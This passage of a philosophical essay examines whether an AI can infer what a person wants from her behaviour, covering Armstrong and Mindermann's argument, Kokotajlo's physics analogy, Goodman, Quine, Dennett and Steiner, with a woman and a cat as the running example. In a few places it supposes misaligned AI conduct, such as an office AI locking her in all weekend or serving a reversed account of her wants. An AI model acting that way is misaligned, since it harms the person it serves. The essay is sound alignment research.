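*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method based on the wrong model of decisions still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. The calculation therefore may not reveal the error. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2018), jsteinhardt gives the example of shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days. If the data don't include the temperature, the model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature. The model can predict sales well and still be wrong about what people like, even if one of its variables is labelled "the utility function".

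Some researchers try to learn part of the planner from behaviour too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies people who pay attention only as far as it is worth the effort. By comparing their choices in several environments, an observer can find ranges for what they want and for how much effort attention takes them. This works because the observer assumes the rest of the planner in advance, namely that people draw correct conclusions from what they notice and then do what is best for them. With fewer assumptions, a bias can be undetectable. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a passive observer can't distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in another with a different scale.

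*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how rewards and behaviour are connected by watching people do tasks where the researchers already know the reward. For instance, an experimenter could pay the woman for each minute she leaves a cat alone and see how often she fails. If she kept stroking it despite the money, a compulsion would seem more likely. But the experimenter would be assuming that she wants the money more than she enjoys the cat, and that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when nobody is paying her. Her behaviour alone can't confirm either assumption.

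Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative assumptions. People judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They hope a few modest ones would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

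Evidence from inside the person might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she calls when the cards give her a better than even chance or when Bob's behaviour suggests that she will lose.

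That works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. A brain has no named variables, so someone who examined the woman's brain would still have to decide which activity counted as wanting the cat and which as failing to resist it.

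## Does the same argument make predictions indeterminate too?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, thinks that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. He says that if it shows that Occam's razor can't reveal what the woman wants, a parallel argument shows that Occam's razor can't reveal the laws of physics. He predicts that most philosophers of science wouldn't find the parallel argument convincing, even if they agreed with its conclusion. That argument also casts doubt on the asymmetry between what she wants and what she would do, because anyone who can't tell which laws are right may be unable to say what she would have done if a cat had come in.

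### Laws and conditions instead of planner and reward

A planner turns a reward function into a policy. In Kokotajlo's version, laws of nature turn initial conditions into a history. If C is the initial conditions, L is the laws and E is every event that ever happens, then

L(C) = E

Physicists hope to find a pair made up of some compact equations and a description of the early universe. But other pairs give the same history:

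- C is empty, and L is the rule that exactly the events in E happen.
- C is the complete list E, and L leaves it as it is.

These don't need a list of everything, which would make them far longer than real physics, because L can use the shortest method of generating E. If the real laws applied to the real conditions produce the whole of history, the first rule can be "whatever those laws would produce from those conditions happens", which is only slightly longer than the laws and conditions. The same trick made the greedy and indifferent planners almost as simple as the woman's policy.

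Kokotajlo asks whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. The usual way to answer is to change the conditions, keep the laws and work out what follows. With the first pair there are no conditions to change, and the law is still that exactly the events in E happen. E contains no launches, so the answer is that no one would have launched missiles even with the codes posted. An AI system that did science this way could give very dangerous advice.

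Yesterday at three the woman was typing and no cat came. According to the first pair, she would have been typing at three whatever anyone had done on the stairs. Under the second pair, adding a cat to the list at three changes nothing else on the list, so she keeps typing and the cat is gone a moment later. Other laws give other answers. Kokotajlo mentions laws with a clause that creates infinite energy after a certain rare interaction that never in fact occurs. A similar clause about cats in that office at three yesterday could make her start singing.

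All these laws fit every event in history, so scientists need another reason to reject them, usually simplicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Newton made a version of Occam's razor the first of his rules of reasoning in the third book of the *Principia*.

### Might the intended decomposition be the simplest?

Kokotajlo thinks the original argument has a gap, not that physics is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate decompositions are almost as simple as the simplest one. Their proof leaves open the possibility that the intended planner and reward function are the simplest way to generate the policy, which Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.

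Suppose again that the shortest program for the woman's policy is 1,000,000 bits long and an extra instruction takes 100 bits. If the hypothesis is true, that program runs her real planner on her real reward function. The indifferent planner has to contain the same program plus an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is 1,000,100 bits long. A search that tried the shortest programs first would find the real pair before the degenerate one. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the real pair would also be about 10³⁰ times as likely, even though the degenerate pair is almost as simple.

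One commenter replied that there must be many decompositions of similar complexity, say N, so the chance that the correct one is the simplest is only about 1/N. Kokotajlo answered that using the razor isn't choosing at random. Anyone can add a pointless twist to a theory and get another of similar length, but a search for the simplest theory will find the one without it.

The reversed decomposition, in which she hates cats and reliably does what she hates, is harder to dismiss this way because it is about as short as the original. Armstrong thinks this alone shows that the razor fails for preferences. Kokotajlo objects that every theory has a twin like this, with some parts reversed so that the changes cancel out, yet the razor works well enough elsewhere. He is right about the twins. Physicists could swap the words "positive" and "negative" for all electric charges and make the same predictions.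 But they never have to find out which charges are really positive, whereas a machine that controls the office door needs the right sign for the value she places on a cat in the room, +1 or −1.

The two also disagreed about whether the intended decomposition is more complex than the policy. Kokotajlo accepts that the decomposition is very complex, but argues that the policy is too, since it comes from a huge and messy neural network. He accepts that nobody has found the decomposition, but notes that nobody has found a complete theory of physics either. He also grants that it contains more information than the policy, including which of her acts are mistakes, but says this is true of any way of generating something. For example, "a thousand digits, all 9" is much shorter than the number it describes, even though it also contains information about how to spell "digits".

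Armstrong replied with an analogy about compressed files. Suppose one file unzips into a picture, and another unzips into the same picture plus a second, very detailed one. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file containing both has to be larger. The first picture stands for her policy, and the second for the full set of facts about her biases, including the fact that paying more for better chocolate isn't a mistake. In the degenerate decompositions, the second picture is almost blank.

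This works only if the biases are partly independent of the policy, and Kokotajlo disputes that they are. If the shortest program for her policy already runs her real planner, describing her biases may take hardly any extra space. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but said that someone would have to show it, and that the failure to find one so far is evidence against there being one.

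Neither Armstrong nor Kokotajlo has settled whether the intended decomposition is the simplest. Armstrong agrees that the result about degenerate decompositions has much stronger formal support than the claim that the intended one is more complex. Kokotajlo doesn't believe his own hypothesis. He suspects that the simplest account of a person's behaviour will have many components and won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on, and he thinks those debates may depend on philosophy.

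Kokotajlo's hypothesis depends on what is inside the program, which Armstrong deliberately ignored in the exchange. But looking inside might not be enough. In an online talk, Armstrong imagines a diagram of a completely known agent. Observations feed into knowledge, knowledge influences preferences, and the two together produce an action. If the labels were erased, someone could swap the boxes for knowledge and preferences and the diagram would make just as much sense. Armstrong accepts that knowing the structure rules out a huge number of possibilities, but thinks too many remain.

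### What physicists are looking for

Stuart Armstrong's main reply to the physics analogy is that it compares the wrong things. Physicists want to know what happens in the world and what would happen in other circumstances. The equivalent for a person is her policy, which already covers situations that never arise. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. Armstrong says elsewhere that people attribute preferences in this sense to find out what to satisfy, and don't expect to predict behaviour any better by doing so.

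As a test, he suggests imagining unlimited reasoning power and unlimited data, including data about counterfactual cases. Physicists with both could finish their work, but someone who knew as much about the woman would have her complete policy and still have to decide whether she likes cats.

Kokotajlo answered that physicists also take a further step. Even if they knew every event in history, they would still want to separate laws from conditions so that they could say what would have happened if someone had posted the codes.

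Kokotajlo and Armstrong are imagining physicists with different data. Kokotajlo's physicists know everything that happens and have to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Armstrong's physicists already know both what happens and what would have happened, so the launch codes no longer puzzle them, and it makes no difference how they write the laws. The observer who can't tell whether the woman likes cats also knows both. This supports Armstrong's claim that the problems are different, but nobody can collect data about counterfactual cases, so it doesn't show how real physicists solve their problem.

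Another contributor pointed out a difference that applies to real data. The laws of physics turn each moment into the next, so history contains many examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and the woman provides only one example. The observer sees her policy, but not the reward function it came from or what her planner would have done with a different one.

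### Can a predictor do without laws?

The commenter who made the 1/N argument also said that predicting people or physical events doesn't require separating laws from conditions, but that answering counterfactual questions does. Someone else suggested a way to answer counterfactual questions without that separation, using a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions. To ask about the launch codes, one would append to the data a video of someone posting them, then see what the method predicts next.

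This also gets rid of the rule that exactly the events in E happen. E doesn't include posting the codes, so a program that prints E doesn't fit the extended data. If the real laws are deterministic, the program that runs them from the real initial conditions is ruled out too, because it doesn't produce the posting either. The remaining programs include some with slightly different initial conditions and some with an exception to the laws. These resemble the two ways of getting a cat into the room without altering the rest of the past too much.

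But the method treats the imagined event as something that has just happened. If someone adds a cat walking through the office door, the method may count the cat as evidence that the woman is bored. That suits a conditional forecast, but not a case where an experimenter carries the cat in. Past events are also a problem. To work out what would have happened if a cat had come in at three o'clock yesterday, we have to add the cat at that point and remove everything recorded later, including a headache that was evidence about her mood. The method can therefore forecast without separating laws from conditions, but it doesn't by itself answer every question about what would have happened.

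### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman, who supplied the example of the unstruck match, showed in the 1950s that ordinary forecasts face a similar problem. Call something "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they disagree about emeralds first examined in 2030 or later. Likewise, if the woman has stroked every cat so far, that fits both "she strokes every cat" and "she strokes every cat until 2030 and ignores them afterwards".

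The second rule sounds more complicated because it mentions a date. Goodman pointed out that whether a rule needs a date depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", because green things are grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was to rely on words with a long record in successful predictions. The length of the shortest program similarly depends on the programming language.

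For forecasts, the choice of language matters less as evidence comes in. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same output in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most roughly the length of a translator between them. A strange language can therefore give a bad forecasting rule only a limited advantage, which the rule loses as its predictions fail. No finite number of cats can eliminate every bad rule, because there is always another with a later date, but each bad rule is wrong about something that could happen. An account of the woman's wants that fits her whole policy never makes a failed prediction, so it keeps whatever advantage the language gave it.

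Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a similar doubt about what people mean. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both, so the sceptic asks what makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant.

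A natural reply is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke had two main objections to this. The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so there may be nothing she would answer. Likewise, her policy may not specify a sensible response to a situation that she couldn't survive or take in. But she could easily take in a cat in the doorway, so this objection doesn't apply to that case.

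The other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. If a person regularly forgets to carry, she may mean addition and make errors, or she may mean some other operation and perform it correctly. Her dispositions determine what she would write down under either description, but not which answers are errors. This is very close to the problem of the planner and the reward function. Someone can accept this objection and still hold that there is one correct answer about what she would write.

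### Producing the situation

Sceptical arguments as general as Goodman's seldom change what anyone does. *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* accepts this for most arguments for radical scepticism, but makes an exception for human preferences, because errors about them matter and favouring simpler explanations doesn't help.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains the difference with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor can help us choose between theories that agree so far but may disagree later, or between theories that will always agree. General relativity and the angel theory are of the second kind, so no observation will ever favour one over the other. This doesn't matter, since an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree about everything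 she will ever do, but an AI system might act very differently depending on which one it followed.

A reply to that essay describes two accounts of what people want that can both fit the same behaviour, given suitable assumptions about irrationality. On one account, a person drinks coffee only because they can't wake up without it, and would prefer not to. On the other, people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it, since anyone who tried it would then behave as if they wanted it.

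The launch codes example is an intermediate case between the angels and Goodman's emeralds. The usual laws agree with the rule "exactly the events in E happen" about everything that ever happens, but the two disagree about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

| Rival accounts | What they agree about | What could show that one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She strokes every cat, or only until 2030 | Everything so far | Bringing her a cat in 2030 |
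| The usual laws, or "exactly these events happen" | Everything that ever happens | No event, although they disagree about what would have happened |
| General relativity, or the angels | Everything that happens or would have happened | Nothing, but no prediction depends on it |
| She likes cats, or she can't resist them | Everything she does or would do | Nothing she does, although a machine that serves her has to choose |

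A conditional forecast belongs in the first row. If one forecaster says she will stroke the next cat that comes in and another says she will ignore it, an experimenter can bring in a cat and see who is right. If they forecast probabilities, he needs many cats, but the worse forecaster will score lower over time. He can also test almost any strange exception in a rival rule, such as one for ginger cats on Thursdays. He can't distinguish the accounts in the last row by bringing in cats, because both already include her reaction to any cat he brings.

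Differences between physical accounts that fit the same results can matter more than the example of the angels suggests. One participant in Kokotajlo's discussion said that interpretations of quantum mechanics differ in this way, which he could accept in physics but not in a theory of what people prefer. But those interpretations disagree about whether an exact physical state would leave her only one possible act. Testing can therefore support a forecast of 0.7 without showing whether a more exact fact underlies it.

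### Yesterday's cat can't be tested either

The experimenter can bring a cat this afternoon and see what she does, but he can't go back and bring one at three o'clock yesterday. Two people who disagree about whether she would have stroked it or ignored it may agree about everything that has happened and ever will. Likewise, the two models of when she stands up fitted every experiment with cats but still disagreed about yesterday. Being able to test forecasts therefore doesn't directly support the claim that there is one correct answer about what she would have done yesterday.

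There is still indirect evidence about what she would have done. A general rule that implies she would have stroked a cat yesterday usually implies something about today as well, and if she ignores today's cat under similar conditions, that is evidence against the rule. This test can't rule out an exception for three o'clock yesterday. The main reason to reject such an exception is that the rule works without it. That reason is weaker when the choice is between liking cats and being unable to resist them, because neither account is simply the other with an exception added.

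Whether anything makes the exception false depends partly on what laws are. If laws make things happen, one set of laws may be the real one even though another fits every event. If they only summarise what happens, as Hume's followers believe, simplicity is part of what makes something a law. "Exactly these events happen" is then not a law, because it summarises nothing, and a pointless exception about yesterday would not be part of a law either.

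Someone could also have tested the answer at the time. If the experimenter had carried a cat upstairs at three yesterday, he would have seen which of the two people was wrong about what she would do. But no matter when he brought the cat, he wouldn't have learned whether she stroked it because she wanted to or because she couldn't stop herself.

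## Are preferences facts about a person or interpretations of them?

Nothing the woman does can show whether she likes cats or can't resist them, but one of the two may still be true of her. Or perhaps saying she likes cats is an interpretation, and more than one interpretation is acceptable. Philosophers have had much the same argument about the meanings of words since 1960, when W. V. Quine published *Word and Object*.

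### Quine's translator and Davidson's charity

Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by watching and listening to its speakers. Suppose they say a certain word whenever a cat appears. The linguist could translate it as "cat" or as "a cat is visiting", and then adjust the translations of other words so that either choice fits everything the speakers would ever say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's thesis is that there are always alternatives like these and that nothing objective makes one of them right. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* adds that Quine meant there are no meanings to discover, not just that they are hard to discover.

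Quine did accept that there are facts about what speakers are disposed to say. His view of language therefore resembles the claim about the woman: there are facts about what people would do, but no further fact about what lies behind it. In a passage that Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine reasons that people learn a language entirely from cues that others can observe too, so comparisons of meaning can be justified only through people's observable responses. He extended this to talk of beliefs and wants. *The intentionality of observation* quotes him as saying that taking such talk at face value means assuming that some translations are objectively correct even though speech dispositions don't determine them, and that this promises "little gain in scientific insight". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that he thought words such as "meaning" didn't belong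 in serious science, though he didn't dismiss them as meaningless.

M. G. Yoes reports a common complaint that this result is hardly surprising if one assumes behaviourism, the view that only observable behaviour counts. The complaint seems fair about wants. A child learns the word "headache" from public cues, such as people groaning and holding their heads, but the word refers to the pain rather than to those cues. People may likewise learn the word "want" by watching what others do and still use it for something that behaviour only partly reveals.

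Donald Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but tried to say more about what limits it. On his account, an interpreter works out a person's meanings, beliefs and wants together, and must follow a principle of charity by treating the person as largely rational and largely right about the world. Charity rules out interpreting the woman as hating everything she pursues. But Davidson didn't think charity leaves only one interpretation, as the philosopher Piers Rawling explains. Nor does charity settle the question about cats, because a charitable interpreter can allow a largely rational person one compulsion.

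Davidson thought the remaining indeterminacy was harmless. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes his example of someone comparing three options. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much she values them, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. The second set comes from multiplying the first by 15 and subtracting 32, so the order is the same and the gaps are still equal. Davidson compared this to temperature, which is real even though water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius.

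The comparison works for the choice of units. But switching between the two accounts of the woman reverses the order of her scores, which changing units never does.

### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett thought Davidson had underestimated the problem, though he also believed that wants are real in a sense. His best-known idea, the intentional stance, is a method of prediction. The neighbour treats the woman as a rational agent, works out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and predicts that she will act accordingly. The method is so efficient that anyone can use it to predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at her head, though nobody could predict this by tracing light into her eyes and signals through her nerves.

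In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that this success depends on patterns that are really there. His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with ten stray dots, stating the rule and listing the exceptions, at about ten bits each, takes fewer. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. With enough stray dots, the rule and its exceptions take at least as many bits as the full list, so the pattern no longer counts as real.

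The same test applies to a world with simple deterministic laws. In the Game of Life, one rule fixes every later state of a grid of cells, and people have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells could play chess. Someone who realised what the cells were doing could guess the next move instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The guess might be wrong, because the program might play badly, but it would save a lot of work. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett holds that how well the stance fits a system's behaviour, from a given observer's point of view, is objective.

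The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Sometimes their predictions differ, even about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each makes a prediction about her on 100 days. Both are right on 65 days and both are wrong on 5. Only Brown is right on 15 days, and only Jones on another 15. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and if there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can learn anything from the other's successes. Each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs, and that an observer may have to choose between them on practical grounds.

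A complete physical description would predict Ella better than either man, but it wouldn't be an account of what she wants. So Dennett can accept that there is one correct answer about what she will do and still deny that there is one about her beliefs and desires.

The rival accounts of the woman and the cat are in one way harder to choose between, because they never make different predictions. Dennett mentions a similar case in a footnote, where two people agree exactly about how a machine will behave but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which program it is really running. His test for real patterns does not help with the cat either, because the account on which the woman likes cats is about as short as the reversed account.

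### Armstrong's preference stance

Armstrong's view that preferences are interpretations builds on Dennett's intentional stance. His "preference stance" allows for the person to be irrational and is meant to help her rather than predict her. An AI system that predicted people perfectly might conclude that they are fully rational and want to do everything they do, and in his view "it would not be wrong".

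If preferences are interpretations, it is surprising that people agree about them so often. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution gave everyone similar machinery for reading other people. In *Is my result wrong* he calls this an empathy module, E. Let h be a record of the woman's behaviour, and let h* be her own inside view of it. Then

E(neighbour, h) ≈ E(colleague, h) ≈ E(woman, h*)

so the neighbour and the colleague agree about what she wants, and she tells them they are right. People also have a prediction module, which takes the output of E and forecasts behaviour. The two evolved together, so a neighbour who thinks that she likes cats will usually predict her well. His success feels like proof that he has found out what she wants, but Armstrong thinks it reflects how the neighbour's mind works.

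Even if people agree about what someone wants because they share the same mental machinery, there may still be real wants for it to detect. People also agree that there is a cat in the room because they have similar eyes, and there really is a cat. But agreement about wants is weaker evidence than agreement about cats. Eyes that showed things in the wrong place would soon have caused trouble, whereas a mental module that produced wrong beliefs about people's wants could have survived as long as those beliefs led to the right predictions.

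Armstrong expects the modules to fail in some cases, because they differ somewhat between people and cultures and work only in fairly typical situations. By "typical" he means anything involving minds much like ours, so he counts *Star Trek*, whose aliens are mostly exaggerated modern humans, as more typical than seventh-century China. People who could redesign their own minds would be a much harder case. In his practical example, a programmer training a system to detect clickbait has to pick out articles that people click on but don't really want to read. The programmer uses their own empathy module to make that judgement, even if the work feels like ordinary debugging.

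One commenter replied that the same argument would prove that computers don't have files. A physicist could predict everything a computer does without mentioning files, and could assign the files in any number of strange ways. But files are a useful approximate description, and the commenter thinks values are too. We could define a file as what appears when someone clicks on the file viewer, and define values by assuming that people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would. This definition of values is sensible, but it adds an assumption that rules out the woman who always does what she hates. Armstrong says many of these disputes are a matter of emphasis. He points out that a conclusion doesn't follow without some assumption, his critics say the assumption is obviously true, and then both sides accept the conclusion.

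### Veedrac's thermometer

Another commenter, Veedrac, disagreed more deeply. They told Armstrong that they prefer a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. They accepted that a reward function is an invented scale and that many scales fit the same person, but argued that many scales fit temperature too, and some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac concluded that having many models of human preferences doesn't prove that preferences are subjective.

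This is Davidson's comparison again, except that Veedrac also allowed for scales that run backwards. Anders Celsius's original scale did, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100. It still measured temperature, but someone who didn't know which way it ran could have burned themselves. Likewise, an AI system could give the lowest scores to what the woman likes best and still serve her, provided it aimed for low scores.

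Armstrong and Veedrac disagree about whether we can test what someone prefers, as we can test which way a thermometer runs by putting a hand in the water. Veedrac suggested that we can, because liking something is an emotional state, and we seem to know which mental states are good and which are bad. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer wouldn't find any specific set of preferences in us. That didn't bother him much, because people can define their preferences well enough through empathy and self-reflection, but he thought an AI would need the human empathy module to reach the same result. Veedrac then asked whether this would still be true of a superintelligent observer that fully understood conscious experience.

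Veedrac's argument is strong when applied to agony. It also gives a reason to think there is some hidden fact about the woman, because if she feels miserable whenever a cat is in the room, she doesn't enjoy its company, however she behaves. But her feelings don't fully determine what she wants. She might enjoy every minute with the cat and still want to be finishing her document. Even an observer who knew exactly how she felt would have to decide how to weigh her enjoyment against her plans.

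### Steiner's several acceptable models

In the essay series *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner argues that there is no single set of true values for an observer to find. The series is named after Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure stops being a good guide once someone tries hard to maximise it. For example, trainers once rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from their pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The problem in that case is easy to see because everyone agrees that the trainers wanted a clean pool.

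In harder cases, Steiner says, the answer depends on choices the observer makes. He has to decide what state the environment is in, which physical system counts as the person, and how to derive a set of wants from that system. He also has to decide what to do when wants conflict and how to extend them to new situations. Suppose the woman's hand goes out to the cat before she thinks about it. If the observer counts only her deliberate thinking as "her", the movement is something that happens to her. If he counts her whole nervous system, it is something she does, and possibly something she wants.

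*Goodhart: Endgame* rejects treating the resulting models as rival guesses at one true answer, each with its own probability, because more than one of them may be acceptable. Steiner still thinks that some models are better than others, and that the choice should depend on how people want others to model them, which he calls their meta-preferences. If the woman would hate an AI system to treat her every impulse as a wish, that counts against a model that does so.

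Steiner acknowledges that this is circular, because the observer needs some model of the woman to learn how she wants him to model her, but Steiner considers that acceptable. However, observers who start with different methods may reach different stable answers. One who goes by what people do may notice that she always judges her friends by their actions, and conclude that she wants the same treatment. Another who goes by what people say may hear her ask others to take her at her word. Each method then supports its own use, so consulting her wishes doesn't show which one is right.

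Steiner also wants AI systems to avoid pushing the world into strange situations where the models disagree sharply. He thinks the idea of human preferences breaks down in those situations, and that there is no hidden paradise among them. One commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want advanced AI to invent new technologies.

A commenter on the first essay raised a different objection, that Steiner had shown only that a person's values are hard to infer. Perhaps no set of beliefs and desires predicts the woman perfectly, the commenter argued, but that is uncontroversial, and one set might still predict her well enough to count as her values. None of Steiner's points ruled this out. Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the assumption that people have an exact utility function with which to compare an AI system's results.

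The objection is right that difficulty alone doesn't show that there is nothing to find. But predicting well enough is too weak a test to establish a single set of values. Brown and Jones both predicted Ella well enough, and saying that the woman is compulsive predicts her behavior as well as saying that she likes cats. If several accounts predict well enough, the critic needs another reason to prefer one, which is the kind of choice Steiner was talking about.

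### Evidence from her brain, her ancestors and what she says

If behaviour can't settle what she wants, other evidence might. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real structures in the brain, so a scientist might one day find something like a stored sentence that means "cats are good". Such a finding would be powerful evidence of what she wants. Dennett thought that the order we see in people's behaviour could instead be the combined effect of many small causes, with no such sentence in the brain. He regarded Fodor's view as possible but thought it went well beyond the evidence.

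Even complete knowledge of how something works can leave its wants open. Armstrong describes a machine that presses a left-hand button over and over. When an outsider presses a third button, it switches to the right-hand one, and the next time it switches back. That is its whole program, but there are at least three natural accounts of what it wants:

- It wants to press the left-hand button, and the outsider sometimes overrides its wishes, as if by coercive brain surgery.
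- It wants to press the right-hand button, and the outsider sometimes frees it from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation.
- The outsider changes which button gives it pleasure, so it always does what it wants.

This example may be too simple to prove much about people, whose brains contain far more that could count as wanting. But as with Alice's poker game, an observer who looks inside a person's brain still has to decide what counts as wanting. If the woman's brain activity while she strokes the cat resembles that of people biting their nails, the stroking looks like a compulsion. However, researchers can recognise a compulsion in a scan only because someone first judged that the nail-biters didn't want to bite their nails.

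Evolution might supply a more independent standard. A commenter on Armstrong's machine suggested asking how the third button affects the machine's evolutionary fitness. If fitness falls whenever the machine switches to the right-hand button, the outsider has damaged it, and the first account is probably correct. If fitness stays the same, the third account is correct. Damage often causes an animal to make more mistakes, so this test provides some evidence. But it assumes that whatever reduces fitness is a mistake, and people often reject that assumption. Couples who use contraception, for example, aren't failing to do what they want. Steiner replied more generally that we can infer what people want from the fact that they evolved only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want.

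The most natural evidence of her preferences is what she says. Suppose she is on the office sofa with the cat on her lap and tells a colleague, "I wish I were exercising." Taken literally, this means she would rather be exercising, and perhaps that the cat is keeping her from it. But she may only want her colleague to think she is the sort of person who exercises. Or she may really want to exercise, but less than she wants to keep enjoying the cat.

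In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that treating what people say as a guide to what they want already requires a normative assumption. People lie, mislead and misunderstand themselves. One could train a machine to recognise unreliable statements, but someone would have to label the examples, and those labels would also be human statements. Regret has the same problem. "I shouldn't have done that" shows that the speaker acted against her wishes only if we assume that the regret is accurate.

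Armstrong shows how much judgement goes into calling something a mistake by changing the experiment in which irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay. Almost everyone calls that effect a bias. Suppose instead that people offer more because the seller compliments them, either privately or on a public broadcast. Armstrong would call the response to the random number a bias, the response to the public compliment perfectly rational, and the response to the private compliment something in between. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, but we judge it differently because of our view of which influences ought to matter to a person. A commenter added that if someone enjoyed letting random numbers influence them, paying extra for the experience would be like buying any other pleasure.

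He also notes that people describe themselves as having a few large, complex wants and tend to dismiss small, isolated ones as quirks or compulsions. So whether the woman's stroking looks like a compulsion may depend on how well it fits the rest of her story. If she has a cat calendar and volunteers at a shelter, nobody will call it a compulsion.

Her remark about exercise is still some evidence of what she wants, even though interpreting it requires an assumption. Suppose she has also paid for a gym, sets an alarm to leave on time, and is visibly relieved when the neighbour comes to collect the cat. Someone could still insist that she has no wish to exercise, but they would need a separate excuse for each fact. Dennett thinks an interpretation can be plainly wrong when its defenders have to rely on increasingly far-fetched stories. We can explain all of these facts with one modest assumption,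 that people's words, plans and feelings usually have something to do with what they want. Her behaviour doesn't prove this assumption, but without it we could say almost nothing about what anyone wants.

### If nobody has definite wants, can an AI system be misaligned?

One commenter used this dispute to argue against Steiner. The commenter reasoned that an aligned AI system does what a person wants, so if there is no fact about what she wants overall, there is no fact about whether the system is aligned with her, and thus no alignment problem. Since there clearly is a problem, the commenter concluded, there must be a fact about what she wants.

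This conclusion is too quick, because a question without a complete answer may still have a partial one. Suppose that two accounts of the woman are acceptable, one on which she enjoys cats and one on which she can't resist them. The table shows how an AI system that runs the office would be judged under each account.

| What the AI does | If she enjoys cats | If she can't resist them | Is it doing what she wants? |
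|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on the heating on a cold morning | Good | Good | Yes |
| Locks her in the office all weekend | Bad | Bad | No |
| Lets the neighbour's cat in | Good | Bad | No single answer |

This is the method of supervaluation that Stalnaker used for vague counterfactuals. The system is definitely misaligned if it acts against her wants on every acceptable account of what she wants. So there can be facts about the worst failures even if there is no fact about the cat. Some indeterminacy may make the designers' job harder, since they can't settle every dispute by checking a correct answer.

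The method works only if "acceptable" excludes some accounts that fit her behaviour. Otherwise, an account in which she wants to spend the weekend locked in the office would count, and the second row would have no answer either. So these facts about alignment depend partly on normative assumptions. Someone who agrees with Veedrac will say that the assumptions are true, because her misery would be real. Armstrong would say it is enough that people share them. Both would still agree that the machine should unlock the door.

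Alignment may also depend on more than wants. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that efforts to align AI with human values tend to assume that preferences express those values concretely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges this focus, partly because a person may hold values that can't be compared on a single scale. It proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role. A system that controls the office door, for instance, might act as a good receptionist would. People could then judge its conduct without first discovering all of the woman's preferences. But a good receptionist pays attention to what visitors and staff seem to want, so the designers would still need some way of interpreting her, even without a score for every minute with the cat.

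## Can predictions of what people would say replace inferred preferences?

If a machine could predict what the woman would say, it might not have to interpret her. Her behaviour doesn't settle whether she likes cats, but there may be one correct answer about what she would say if asked whether to let the cat in. A designer could then skip the reward function and have the machine act on its prediction of her reply.

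### What unperformed behaviour adds

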